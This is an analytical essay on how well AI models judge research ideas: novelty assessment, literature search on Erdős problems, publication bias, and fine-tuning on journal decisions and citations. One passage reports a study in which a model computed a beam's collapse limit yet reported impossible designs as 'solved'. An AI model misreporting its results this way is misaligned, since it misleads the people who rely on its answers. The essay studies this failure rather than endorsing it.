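Copies of a model are much less useful than a panel of experts if the copies share most of their errors. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.7, averaging a hundred copies leaves a variance of 0.703, compared with 1 for a single copy. Copies can't reduce the variance by more than 30%, however many are used, so together they are equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent judges. This fits Cunningham's remark that one query to a knowledge-sharing model can reveal what an expert would think, while further queries add little.

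The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, though researchers have begun to measure how alike models' ideas are. Using models from several companies should lower it, but perhaps not by much, since they learn from much of the same text. Adding a person may help more. If a person and a model are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging their judgments leaves a variance of 0.6, which is lower than the variance from averaging a hundred copies of the model with a correlation of 0.7.

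Shared errors would also matter if a whole field took advice from the same model. Laboratories that choose their own projects make different mistakes, so some will probably be working on what others have overlooked. If they all consult the same model, they may all overlook the same things.

### What the consensus misses

Write the value of a research idea as

V = C + D

where C is the field's shared estimate of its value and D is whatever the consensus misses. If the field makes full use of what it knows, D has no correlation with C. A model that reproduced the consensus perfectly would know C exactly and nothing about D.

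Such a model could still do well on a benchmark. If C accounts for half of the variation in value, the model's correlation with true value is about 0.71, and it picks the better of two randomly drawn ideas 75% of the time. But when the field rates two ideas equally, the model does no better than chance at picking the better one.

Those are often the choices that matter, because researchers crowd into directions that the field rates highly. Suppose the field values direction A at 10 and direction B at 6, and each person already working on a direction reduces what a newcomer could add by 1. People will join A until it is no more attractive than B. Once A has five researchers and B has one, a newcomer expects to add 5 in either. If B is really worth 9, she would add 8 by choosing it, but a model of the consensus would rate the two equally. Investors have the same difficulty with a company that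 everyone knows is excellent, because the share price already reflects that.

In practice crowding is never this complete. Researchers can't change fields quickly, grants commit them for years, and many stay in directions that their colleagues think are exhausted. The consensus can therefore still help a newcomer choose a direction. What one field misses may also be common knowledge in another, where a broad reader like Swanson could find part of D.

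Many neglected questions have no consensus about them. Terence Tao told Patel that almost all of the roughly 50 Erdős problems that AI had helped to solve by March 2026 had essentially no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually without writing anything up. A model didn't need to disagree with the experts to make progress, since the experts had hardly looked. That is a real advantage of breadth, but nobody had to judge these problems important before trying AI on them, since people had, according to Tao, run AI systems on every open problem in the collection.

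### Hunches from failed projects

A researcher who correctly rejects the consensus often starts with a hunch. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that people develop hunches as they work and that current AI systems can't. Scientists look for patterns while their experiments run and often become convinced of something long before they can explain it. A model forms most of its unspoken knowledge during training. It can read new results later, but Lee thinks it has no reliable way to turn them into new intuitions.

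AI agents, which work on long tasks with little supervision, keep notes to get around the limits of a model's working memory. Lee compares this to hiring a different temporary worker every week and having each one write instructions for the next. The notes can be very thorough, and an agent can read them in seconds. But a model can't write down a hunch it can't yet put into words, so the intuitions it forms in one session are lost to the next. Patel has come to emphasise the same weakness. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi quotes his complaint that models don't get better over time as a human employee would.

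Failure is an important source of these hunches. A reader of Understanding AI, which published Lee's essay, commented that an expert's hunch is trustworthy because the expert has made decisions and "paid for the wrong ones". Another pointed out that a laboratory repeating an experiment often has to fly in someone from the original team to show them how to get the equipment working. Papers usually omit such details, along with most failed projects.

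Lee opens with an example that partly undercuts his argument. He gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay, and it correctly named him as the author but couldn't point to any feature that gave him away. Evidently a model can learn to recognize something from text even if nobody has described it. It might learn from a million papers which kinds of project tend to work, just as it learned Lee's style. But it had all of Lee's published writing to learn his style from, and it can't learn from failed projects that nobody wrote up.

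Personal experience is also a poor way to learn strategic judgment, since a scientist completes few projects and their outcomes depend heavily on luck. The published record covers far more projects, though it leans towards successes. Experience should have a bigger advantage in tactical judgment, where feedback comes sooner. Even there, a commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argues that the main obstacle for AI on most useful tasks is not a lack of on-the-job learning but other problems, such as confusion or weakness at acting independently.

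Developers could also give models experience of their own. In reply to Lee, one reader suggested that a company could periodically retrain a model on everything its agents had recorded, and another noted that an AI computer scientist can easily run its own experiments. Those records would include the dead ends that people leave out of papers, and a company with thousands of agents could collect more of them in a month than a scientist sees in a lifetime. But the agents' failures would be weak evidence about the ideas until the agents could run experiments well, so judgment gained this way would again come after skill at execution.

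## Can models tell whether an idea is new?

Deciding whether an idea is new should suit a language model better than any other part of research judgment, because the answer depends so heavily on what other people have written. But "new" can mean either that nobody has had the idea before, which is a matter of searching, or that the idea is a real advance, which takes judgment. A survey of commuting habits in a town that nobody has surveyed is new only in the first sense. A model that knows the literature well could be excellent at the search and still be a poor judge of what counts as an advance.

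### Finding forgotten solutions

The best evidence about searching comes from the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online index that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" here roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one. A model that finds a published solution to an open problem has therefore found something that a competent human searcher missed.

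Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the finds began. One evening that October, Sawhney noticed that problem #339 looked too easy to be open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a solution. This time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. He and Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial results on about ten others. By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of roughly 100 problems to solved, mostly by searching the literature.

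Some of these solutions were in papers that never mentioned Erdős. Google's Gemini found the solution to problem #1089 in an offhand remark, made in a 1981 paper without awareness that it settled the problem. A keyword search would have been unlikely to find it. These finds suggest that models can sometimes recognize that two differently worded statements are equivalent.

Mathematics is a favourable case, because a problem has an exact statement and a specialist who has the right paper can check whether it contains the solution. Erdős problems are unusual even within mathematics. Solutions to the obscure ones often go unnoticed and later papers rarely cite them, so the collection probably has more forgotten solutions than most fields do. The collection also gets a lot of attention. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examines 50 AI claims about open problems, 14 of which concern Erdős problems.

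### When a search finds nothing

A researcher who asks a model whether her idea is new hopes it will find no earlier work, but that result is much weaker evidence than a reference she can check.

AI solutions to Erdős problems show how often such a search misleads people. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved a version of problem #728 with very little help. Tao wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the result wasn't already in the literature. But he added that for most of the earlier problems AI had apparently solved, someone later found a published solution. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* also reports his warning that people rarely publicise failures, so we can't tell from the successes how often the tools work. The same applies to searches, because people rarely report that ChatGPT missed a paper.

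A short calculation shows why an AI solution deserves particular suspicion. Suppose that 30% of the problems on a list have a published solution, and that a search finds the solution four times in five when there is one. After an empty search, the chance that a solution exists in print is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

Now suppose a model has just solved the problem easily. Somebody is more likely to have solved an easy problem before, so the starting figure might be 70% instead of 30%. After the same empty search, there is still about a 32% chance that somebody has solved it before. These numbers are invented, but they show that the ideas a model finds easiest to produce need the most thorough search.

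First Proof, the test of AI on unpublished mathematics, had a similar problem in its first round. Its organisers tried the questions on language models beforehand to check that the models hadn't already seen the answers. Yet a partial proof of one problem soon turned up online, in an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website. Hairer, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, had overlooked the proof himself. A model's failure to produce an answer is weak evidence that no answer exists, especially since models recall rare material poorly.

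*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026) describes how Google's researchers used Gemini to work through 700 Erdős problems marked as open. They found it harder to determine whether a solution already existed than to check the proofs. Many of Gemini's solutions were technically correct but mathematically empty, because Gemini had misread the problem or its notation. The right human expert could have solved most of the problems the project resolved.

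AI systems now also attempt problems outside Erdős's collection. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that made 3,800 automated attempts at open questions from research papers, but people still have to assess its output.

Even a perfect search wouldn't settle how new a result is. For problem #728, people found similar results with similar proofs. Whether the new proof is an advance or a minor variation depends on how much the differences matter, which a search can't determine. Outside mathematics, the same question comes up for almost every idea, since some earlier study nearly always resembles it.

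### Questions that only look new

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested whether models can recognize an advance. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, consists of 1,434 research questions from 746 well-cited computer science papers that appeared between January 2025 and April 2026. For each paper, language models identified the earlier work that had influenced it most, then the gaps in that work that the paper addressed. From these, the models wrote the questions that the paper's authors had in effect set out to answer. People checked 50 of the questions and agreed that the source paper addressed every one.

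Sinhahajari and colleagues then gave six models the earlier papers without the later one, and asked each model to find gaps and write five questions. Two judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, on non-obviousness and on how well it addressed a gap.

The main comparison favours the model because it sets the authors' one question against the best of the model's five. If all six were equally good and the judge never gave a tie, one of the model's questions would come top five times in six, or 83% of the time. When Gemini scored all six together for non-obviousness, it ranked one of GPT-5.5's questions first 79% of the time and gave a tie another 12% of the time. So that result alone is little evidence that Gemini overrates machine-written questions.

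The comparison with people is more informative. For 50 of the papers, two experts in the field compared the paper's own question with the best of GPT-5.5's, without knowing which was which, and judged which was less obvious.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
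| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Some of the model judges' preference is built in, because the best of the five on RQ-Bench is whichever question they score highest, but the experts' preference isn't built in this way. If the judges had valued what the experts valued, the question they scored highest should have been a serious competitor to the authors' question.

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions looked like research gaps but were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure this with software that compares the meanings of texts. That failed because the authors' questions scored as closer to the background papers than the machine-written ones did. They then asked the model judges whether each question stayed too close to a single paper, dataset or metric. Gemini rated the authors' question as broader in 82%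 of the 50 cases and DeepSeek in 90%, which reversed the judges' earlier verdicts.

When the model judges tried to pick the less obvious question, they agreed with an expert in 22% to 40% of cases. When they picked the broader question instead, their choice matched the expert's pick for the less obvious one in 46% to 76% of cases, which appeared to be a large improvement.

But nearly all of that improvement came from the judges changing which side they usually favoured. Always picking the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%. Neither model judge reached the corresponding figure for either expert. Asking about narrowness usefully corrected the judges' general preference for machine-written questions, but there's no sign that it helped them recognize when an expert would prefer one.

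The experts didn't agree much with each other about particular cases either. They made the same choice in 60% of cases, but they would have agreed in about 49% by chance, given how often each preferred the authors' question. With only 50 cases, that difference could be luck.

Sinhahajari and colleagues also tried to fix the questions themselves by removing some constraining instructions from the prompt. Gemini then rated its own questions as broad as the authors', but its originality scores for them fell from 2.39 to 1.90. In a second test with 50 cases, both experts still usually preferred the authors' question, and asking the judges about narrowness raised their agreement with the experts only from 30–40% to 42–50%.

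One explanation is that the model judges don't separate the two meanings of "new". The more details a question specifies, the less likely anyone has asked exactly that before, so a narrow question is nearly always new in the literal sense. Broad questions often resemble earlier ones, even when they are better questions. A judge that mostly checks for a match in the literature will therefore tend to reward narrow questions, and wide knowledge of the literature won't correct this.

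The test sets a high standard because the published questions come from highly cited papers. An ordinary researcher's questions might not have beaten GPT-5.5's so easily. The experts may also have recognized some of the published questions.

For *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language processing conference, along with the reviewers' comments on each paper's novelty. They gave a model only the novelty claims from each paper's introduction and asked it to write its own assessment. They concluded that current models have a limited understanding of novelty.

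This is weaker evidence than RQ-Bench because reviewers know what else people in the field have done, while the models had to work from the authors' description of their contribution. Some of the measures are also crude. "Correctness", for example, compares the model's shares of positive, neutral and negative comments with the reviewers' shares, so a model could get a perfect score while praising the wrong things.

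### Asking the scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago ran a much larger test in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses.

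One example from Bao and colleagues concerns small loans to groups of poor borrowers, in which every member is liable if one defaults. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more reliably than similar people repay individual loans. The human hypothesis is that group members monitor and put pressure on one another. Bao and colleagues discarded any puzzle or background that gave the hypothesis away. Then 26 language models proposed their own hypotheses, which hardly ever predicted no effect.

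Each paper's author received five of these hypotheses, selected to be as different as possible. The author rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility (how easily someone could design an experiment to test it), probability of being true, and willingness to adopt it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

The authors were well placed to judge, since they had worked on the same puzzles. But the survey defined novelty as how far a hypothesis went beyond the puzzle and background that the model had received, whether or not anyone else had proposed it. The survey therefore tests judgment much more than search. When deciding whether to adopt a hypothesis, the scientists gave an extra point of probability about two and a half times the weight of an extra point of novelty.

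Bao and colleagues gave the same rating instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before answering. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on novelty, feasibility or probability. Deep Research did best. Bao and colleagues also showed the models each scientist's own ideas so they could judge from that scientist's point of view. This usually helped a little, but it made Deep Research less accurate on novelty when the papers it had found conflicted with the scientist's perspective.

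The models also rated almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

To compare the models with other methods, Bao and colleagues turned the scientists' ratings into 5,000 pairs of hypotheses. They scored each hypothesis separately and checked whether the scientist's preferred one in each pair got the higher score. On novelty, established methods, such as counting unusual word combinations, did about as well as chance. Deep Research was right 43% of the time, DeepSeek R1 41% and Gemini 30%.

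The models' scores below 50% are probably a result of the scoring procedure. The scientist always had a preference, but a model could give both hypotheses the same score, which counted as a mistake. Suppose a model gives equal scores to 40% of pairs and is right about 60% of the rest. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, even though it does better than chance when it makes a choice.

The models did better when Bao and colleagues asked them directly which hypothesis was more novel. Deep Research was then right 61% of the time, DeepSeek R1 55% and Gemini 53%. A correlation of 0.35 would also give about 61% on random pairs, so the two methods give similar estimates of the best model's skill. However, that model often changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of which was better. Some of its apparent skill may therefore come from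 the wording of the question.

These three judges were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The RQ-Bench judges were more recent and still disagreed with experts, though on a different task and with far fewer cases.

### Training on the scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues also trained a judge of their own. They started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and taught it to give each hypothesis a score r. For a pair in which the scientist preferred hypothesis a to hypothesis b, training reduced the quantity

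−log σ(r(a) − r(b) − λm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here m is the difference between the scientist's two ratings, and λ controls how much that difference counts. The quantity is small only when a's score exceeds b's by clearly more than λm. The model therefore has to learn which hypothesis the scientist preferred and how strongly.

Five hypotheses make ten possible pairs per scientist, but Bao and colleagues trained the model on only four. The other six follow logically from those four, and including them made the model memorise its examples. It then got about 90% of the training pairs right but fewer than 60% of new ones.

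On new pairs of hypotheses, the version trained for biology picked the more novel one 69% of the time, the medicine version 67%, the social science version 64%, and the chemistry version, which had much less data, 60%. A single model trained on all four fields scored 62% or 63% in each.

Bao and colleagues compare these results with a human agreement rate of 61%. That is how often a second reviewer agreed with the first about which of two papers was better, based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. The comparison is loose because the reviewers were scoring whole papers, mostly in computer science, not the novelty of hypotheses in biology or social science. The survey doesn't provide a better figure, since each author rated a separate set of hypotheses. The trained model's score is therefore similar to a typical level of agreement between reviewers, but that doesn't show that it judges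 novelty better than a scientist would.

The trained model's prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses, and scientists gave lower novelty ratings to machine hypotheses that resembled their own. The model could therefore get some answers right by measuring that resemblance, even if it couldn't judge what would be new to the field.

Even so, the result counts somewhat against the view that wide knowledge brings good judgment. Qwen3-14B is far smaller than DeepSeek R1 and almost certainly knows less of the literature, yet after training on a few thousand scientists' opinions, it predicted the scientists' ratings better. A lack of reading probably doesn't explain R1's worse predictions. The training gave Qwen3-14B something that R1 hadn't learned from the literature, or at least hadn't used when asked for a rating.

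As Bao and colleagues acknowledge, training of this kind is also limited because it can copy only scientists' current taste, and their standards of novelty change as a field develops. A hypothesis that scientists rated as surprising may be commonplace a few years later, so the model will need new ratings to keep up.

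## Do models know what has been tried and failed?

Warning researchers about ideas that have already failed could be one of the most useful applications of a model's wide knowledge of the literature, since a single warning might save a researcher a year. But a model can learn only of failures that somebody wrote down, and researchers often don't bother. So when a search for earlier work finds nothing, the idea may be new, or several people may have tried it and given up without telling anyone.

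### The file drawer

The file-drawer effect is the tendency of failed results and null results (findings of no effect, relation or difference) to go unpublished. It is hard to measure because unpublished studies leave few traces. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), got round this by starting with a complete list of studies and finding out what happened to each one.

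The list came from TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. TESS selects proposals by peer review and requires samples large enough to detect an effect, so its null results are unlikely to come from small or careless studies. Its archive listed 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for papers based on them and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found nothing. They classed a study's results as strong if all or most of its hypotheses were supported, null if all or most were not, and mixed otherwise. After exclusions, 221 studies remained.

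| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |

Most of the null results never reached a journal because researchers wrote up only 17 of the 48 null studies. Of those 17, 10 were published, a similar share to the 56 of 87 for strong results. Franco and colleagues also had emails from 26 researchers explaining why they hadn't written up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit, so in those two cases the literature contains the opposite of what the better study found.

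Nearly two-thirds of these null results were never written up. For a language model, this is worse than if journals had rejected the papers, because rejected manuscripts may still turn up in training data.

### What a reader of everything would infer

Suppose 20 laboratories try a method and it works in four, a success rate of 20%. If they publish 60% of successes and 20% of failures, roughly the rates for strong and null results in TESS, the literature will contain on average 2.4 successes and 3.2 failures. Someone who read all of it would infer a success rate of 43%, more than twice the true one.

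The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

apparent odds = true odds × (share of successes published / share of failures published)

In the example, the true odds of success are 4/16, or 0.25. Successes are three times as likely as failures to be published, so the apparent odds are 0.75, or a success rate of 43%. The table keeps the publication rate for successes at 60% and varies the rate for failures.

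| Share of failures published | Successes in print | Failures in print | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 9.6 | 20% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 5% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 2% | 2.4 | 0.3 | 88% |

Psychology may belong near the bottom of this table. Sungmin Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. If 44% is the true rate, the ordinary literature overstates the odds of success about thirtyfold. Suppression of negative results probably explains only part of that gap, because researchers may use registered reports for riskier ideas, and some may reanalyse data until an effect appears.

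A model could correct part of this bias by learning to discount published success rates, since its training data include studies of the file-drawer effect. If the bias were the same for every method, it wouldn't change their ranking, because multiplying all the odds by three leaves them in the same order. Sungmin Lee argues that models instead inherit the bias and overrate the chances of success, but he acknowledges that nobody has tested this. He proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, asking for each trial's probability of success, and comparing the answers with the outcomes.

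A model can't use such a discount to identify which particular ideas have failed. Suppose five groups independently try an approach and all fail. If each failure has a 20% chance of being published, there is a 33% chance that none will be. If each has a 5% chance, that rises to 77%. When no failure is published, the approach looks untried, and a model that favours novelty may recommend it to a sixth group.

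### Proposing a null and recalling a failure

Models also seldom predict that something will have no effect. Bao and colleagues asked 26 models for hypotheses about puzzles from recent preprints and used a text classifier to count the null hypotheses. Scientists rarely propose null hypotheses in their own papers, but all 26 models proposed them even less often. Two of the models were agents that search the web. Searching should have helped, because a null hypothesis is interesting mainly when earlier work has led people to expect an effect.

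Bao and colleagues think the file-drawer effect is the simplest explanation. But the comparison may be slightly unfair to the models. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors knew their results and could have framed the paper around a null result. The models were given only the puzzle, and a question such as why group loans have higher repayment rates encourages an answer that names a cause.

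Bao and colleagues also searched for null claims in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. About three-quarters of the papers made none. That share had been falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but then it rose sharply. Bao and colleagues attribute the rise to researchers' use of AI. The timing fits, but other changes in publishing during the same years could also explain it. Their classifier also relies on typical wording such as "no effect", so it may miss null results that an AI writing tool has rephrased. If Bao and colleagues are right, future models will learn from a record with even fewer failures.

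Neither finding shows how much models know about past failures. A model might know that a drug has failed in three trials and still, when asked for hypotheses, suggest a treatment that could work.

No published study seems to test this knowledge directly by describing a plan that has already failed and checking whether a model points that out. The closest is a memorization test in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026). It gives a model the reference to a paper and asks for the direction of the finding, with "null" as one possible answer. But a researcher who needs a warning has only a plan, so the model must recall the failure without being given the reference.

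A model that can recognize a dead end may still not mention it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which were physically impossible, such as a steel beam loaded beyond the point of collapse. Claude Opus 5 accurately calculated the physical limit of a beam or a spinning disk in all ten separate tests that asked only for that limit. But when asked for a full set of answers, it rejected only one of 20 impossible beams. It sometimes wrote that the load was too great and still reported the problem as "solved". When asked only whether each design in a new set was feasible, it rejected every impossible one.

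These failures follow from physics, not from the history of a field, so the result may not apply to research advice. Newer models also did much better, and Opus 5.5 rejected all 20 beams. Still, a researcher who asks a model to plan her project should probably ask separately whether anyone has tried it and whether it can work.

### Giving models the failures

Defenders of breadth can reply that scientists record many more failures than they publish as papers. Some conferences post rejected submissions online. Machine-learning papers often include ablation tables, which show how a system performs when each part is removed in turn, so a successful paper may report several ideas that didn't help. Code repositories contain abandoned versions, and laboratories keep logs of their experiments. A model could learn from the failures of thousands of laboratories, while a researcher knows her own and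 some of her colleagues'.

Preregistrations, in which researchers state what they will test before they collect data, would help a model learn even from studies that never led to a paper. In the TESS data, 31 of the 45 studies that nobody wrote up (69%) had null results, compared with 22% of all the studies. A model that matched preregistrations to later papers could therefore treat a missing paper as a sign of a null result, though a weaker one in fields where studies often stop for lack of money.

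Some of these records would be misleading. Sungmin Lee distinguishes failures caused by a bad method from sound experiments that found nothing, and notes that in some cases nobody can tell which happened. If a model counts every failed run against the idea behind it, it will warn people off good ideas that someone tested badly.

Chemistry provides some evidence that models can learn from failures. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* says that chemists don't publish unsuccessful reactions and suggests that electronic lab notebooks could help collect them. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the products of reactions. When they had few successful reactions to train on, adding failed ones improved its predictions. In one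 dataset, 20 successes were enough when the model also had at least 40 times as many failures.

A small pilot by Hanchun Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested whether records of failure help AI agents do research. One agent turned each attempt at simulating certain wave equations into a short record of what had happened and what to try instead. Other agents then worked on three new problems. With no records they solved none, with records of successes they solved one, and with records of failures they solved all three. Methods that had worked on simpler equations failed on harder ones, and the failure records showed the agents where. But there were 43 records of failure and 15 of success, so the failure records may have helped more just because there were more of them.

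The largest test covers AI research. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models, including failures. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various untried changes would help, then compared its ranking with the measured results. The average rank correlation across five settings was 0.51 without any records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Under the usual normality assumptions, this means the model would correctly pick the better of two changes about 79% of the time with records, up from about 68% without them.

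In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models with and without records of what happened in similar experiments. The best model without the records had a correlation of 0.62, while the worst model with them had 0.64. Giving a model the records helped much more than making it reason for longer. This is fairly strong evidence that general reading can't replace such records, at least for tactical judgment.

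General knowledge was still useful for deciding which records applied. One proposed change concerned Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so averaging the most similar records predicted an improvement. But this system already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any records.

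A model can avoid more failures without proposing better ideas on average. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol propose changes to the training of small language models, then carried them out. For models that write one word at a time, giving it 300 records of earlier experiments cut the share of harmful proposals from 53% to 30%, but the average gain stayed about the same. For diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in stages, the share fell from 39% to zero and the average gain more than doubled.

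Records are also less useful for problems unlike the ones they came from. When Lin and colleagues removed all the records for one family of models, records from other families barely improved GPT-6 Sol's proposals for it. In Wang and colleagues' study, records from other settings helped more, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, but the model only had to rank changes it was given. If records barely help even between neighbouring model families, one laboratory's log may be of little use in a different field.

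Some failures are also hard to foresee from a plan, even after training on many examples. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained on the outcomes of machine-learning programs, including crashes. The model predicted every syntax error, because those are visible in the code, but did worst on programs that ran out of time.

The experiments behind Wang and colleagues' records used about 172,000 hours on high-end AI chips, or 65 hours per record. AI companies already run experiments on this scale and could keep all the results, but they have commercial reasons not to share them. Any archive would still lack the older failures that researchers never wrote down.

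## Can models rank research directions?

Nobody can look up which research direction is best, so researchers test models against recorded decisions and outcomes of past research, such as which journal accepted a paper, how many citations it received, or whether its method beat a rival. Models' scores vary widely depending on whether they were trained on such records and how the question is posed.

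### Models as released

An informal test from December 2025 examined whether models could predict papers' citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, over their first 15 months. It covered 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning (training by reward) for language models. A judge model compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and its choices produced a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted poorly, and longer summaries of the methods didn't help much.

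This is weak evidence of bad judgment. All 38 papers came from one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, so the test left out most of the obvious failures. With so few papers, even a correlation of 0.3 could be luck. No human researchers attempted the task, so nobody knows what a good score would be. Citation velocity also favours methods that other people can reuse quickly. An alternative is to take a model whose training ended just before some advance, ask how it would approach the problem, and compare its proposal with what worked. That avoids relying on citations but still rewards a model for guessing the approach that the field happened to take.

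In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) ran a larger test. They turned 120 management articles published after June 2025 into short pitches, which gave the research question and its theoretical background but no methods, results, authors or journal. Models had to say which of four journal tiers each article came from. There were 30 pitches per tier, so guessing would give 25%. Eleven leading models from early 2026 averaged 31%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 39%.

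Many of the errors came from how the models used the scale. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches was better, the four off-the-shelf models they tried were right 74% to 79% of the time. Bao and colleagues also found that models judged the novelty of hypotheses better when comparing them than when rating them one by one.

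The average four-tier score of 31% badly understates how well these models can tell a top-journal idea from a weak one, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation again assumes that the judge's scores and the true ranking follow a joint normal distribution. A judge that is right on 77% of pairs from different tiers then has a correlation of about 0.65 with the journals' ranking. If it ranked all the pitches and divided them into four equal groups, it would put about 45% in the right tier.

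### Training on journal decisions

Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned four models, training them further on journal decisions. Each example was a pitch followed by its one-word tier. After training on 4,479 examples from management, none of which were in the test, the models scored between 55% and 59%. The best was Qwen3-4B, a small open model that took about an hour to fine-tune on one chip.

Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches each and were right 36% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 42% of the 89 pitches where the vote wasn't tied, about 18 points below the best fine-tuned model. A panel of 174 junior researchers did about as well as the editors.

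The experts' score has the same weakness as the untrained models' score. The editors hardly agreed on exact tiers but agreed moderately on which pitches were better. They might have done much better if someone had asked them to compare pairs.

Only GPT-4.1 has scores on both tasks before and after training, so we can use its results to estimate what the training changed. Its accuracy on pairs rose from 76% to 84%. Under the normal assumptions, a judge with those accuracies that used the scale well would score about 44% and 54% on the four-tier test. GPT-4.1 went from about 25% to 55%. So roughly two-thirds of its gain on that test came from learning to use the scale, and a third from ranking the ideas better.

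Gong and colleagues repeated the training in seven other social sciences. The best fine-tuned model in each field scored from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged only 34% and 31% across all eight fields. The fine-tuned models were also more confident when they were right. On the 10% of pitches they were most confident about, they averaged 95%. The editors' confidence didn't predict their accuracy.

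The psychology score looks too high to measure how good the ideas are, because journals also reject papers for weak data or faulty analysis, which a pitch doesn't show. A model may instead have learned which subjects and theories the journals in each tier prefer. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would do better than chance if such surface cues were enough, but training is what would teach a model these cues.

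The models' skill was also quite specific to the field and period of their training data. The management models averaged only 32% to 38% on the other seven fields. One model scored 47% on the newer pitches when trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020, and 58% when trained on recent papers. The version trained on older papers rated too many pitches as exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at the journals.

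### Training on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citation counts from 2.1 million preprints, mostly in physics, computer science and mathematics. Raw counts favour older papers and larger fields, so they paired each paper with another from the same subcategory and about the same date. If the two papers have c₁ and c₂ citations, with c₁ the larger, the pair qualifies only when

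c₁ − c₂ ≥ 8 and (c₁ − c₂)/c₁ ≥ 0.3.

A paper with 30 citations can therefore be paired with one that has 20, but a paper with 100 can't be paired with one that has 80. This rule produced 720,341 training pairs. The 1,000 main test pairs had wider gaps, with the two papers differing by at least 32 citations and by at least half the larger count.

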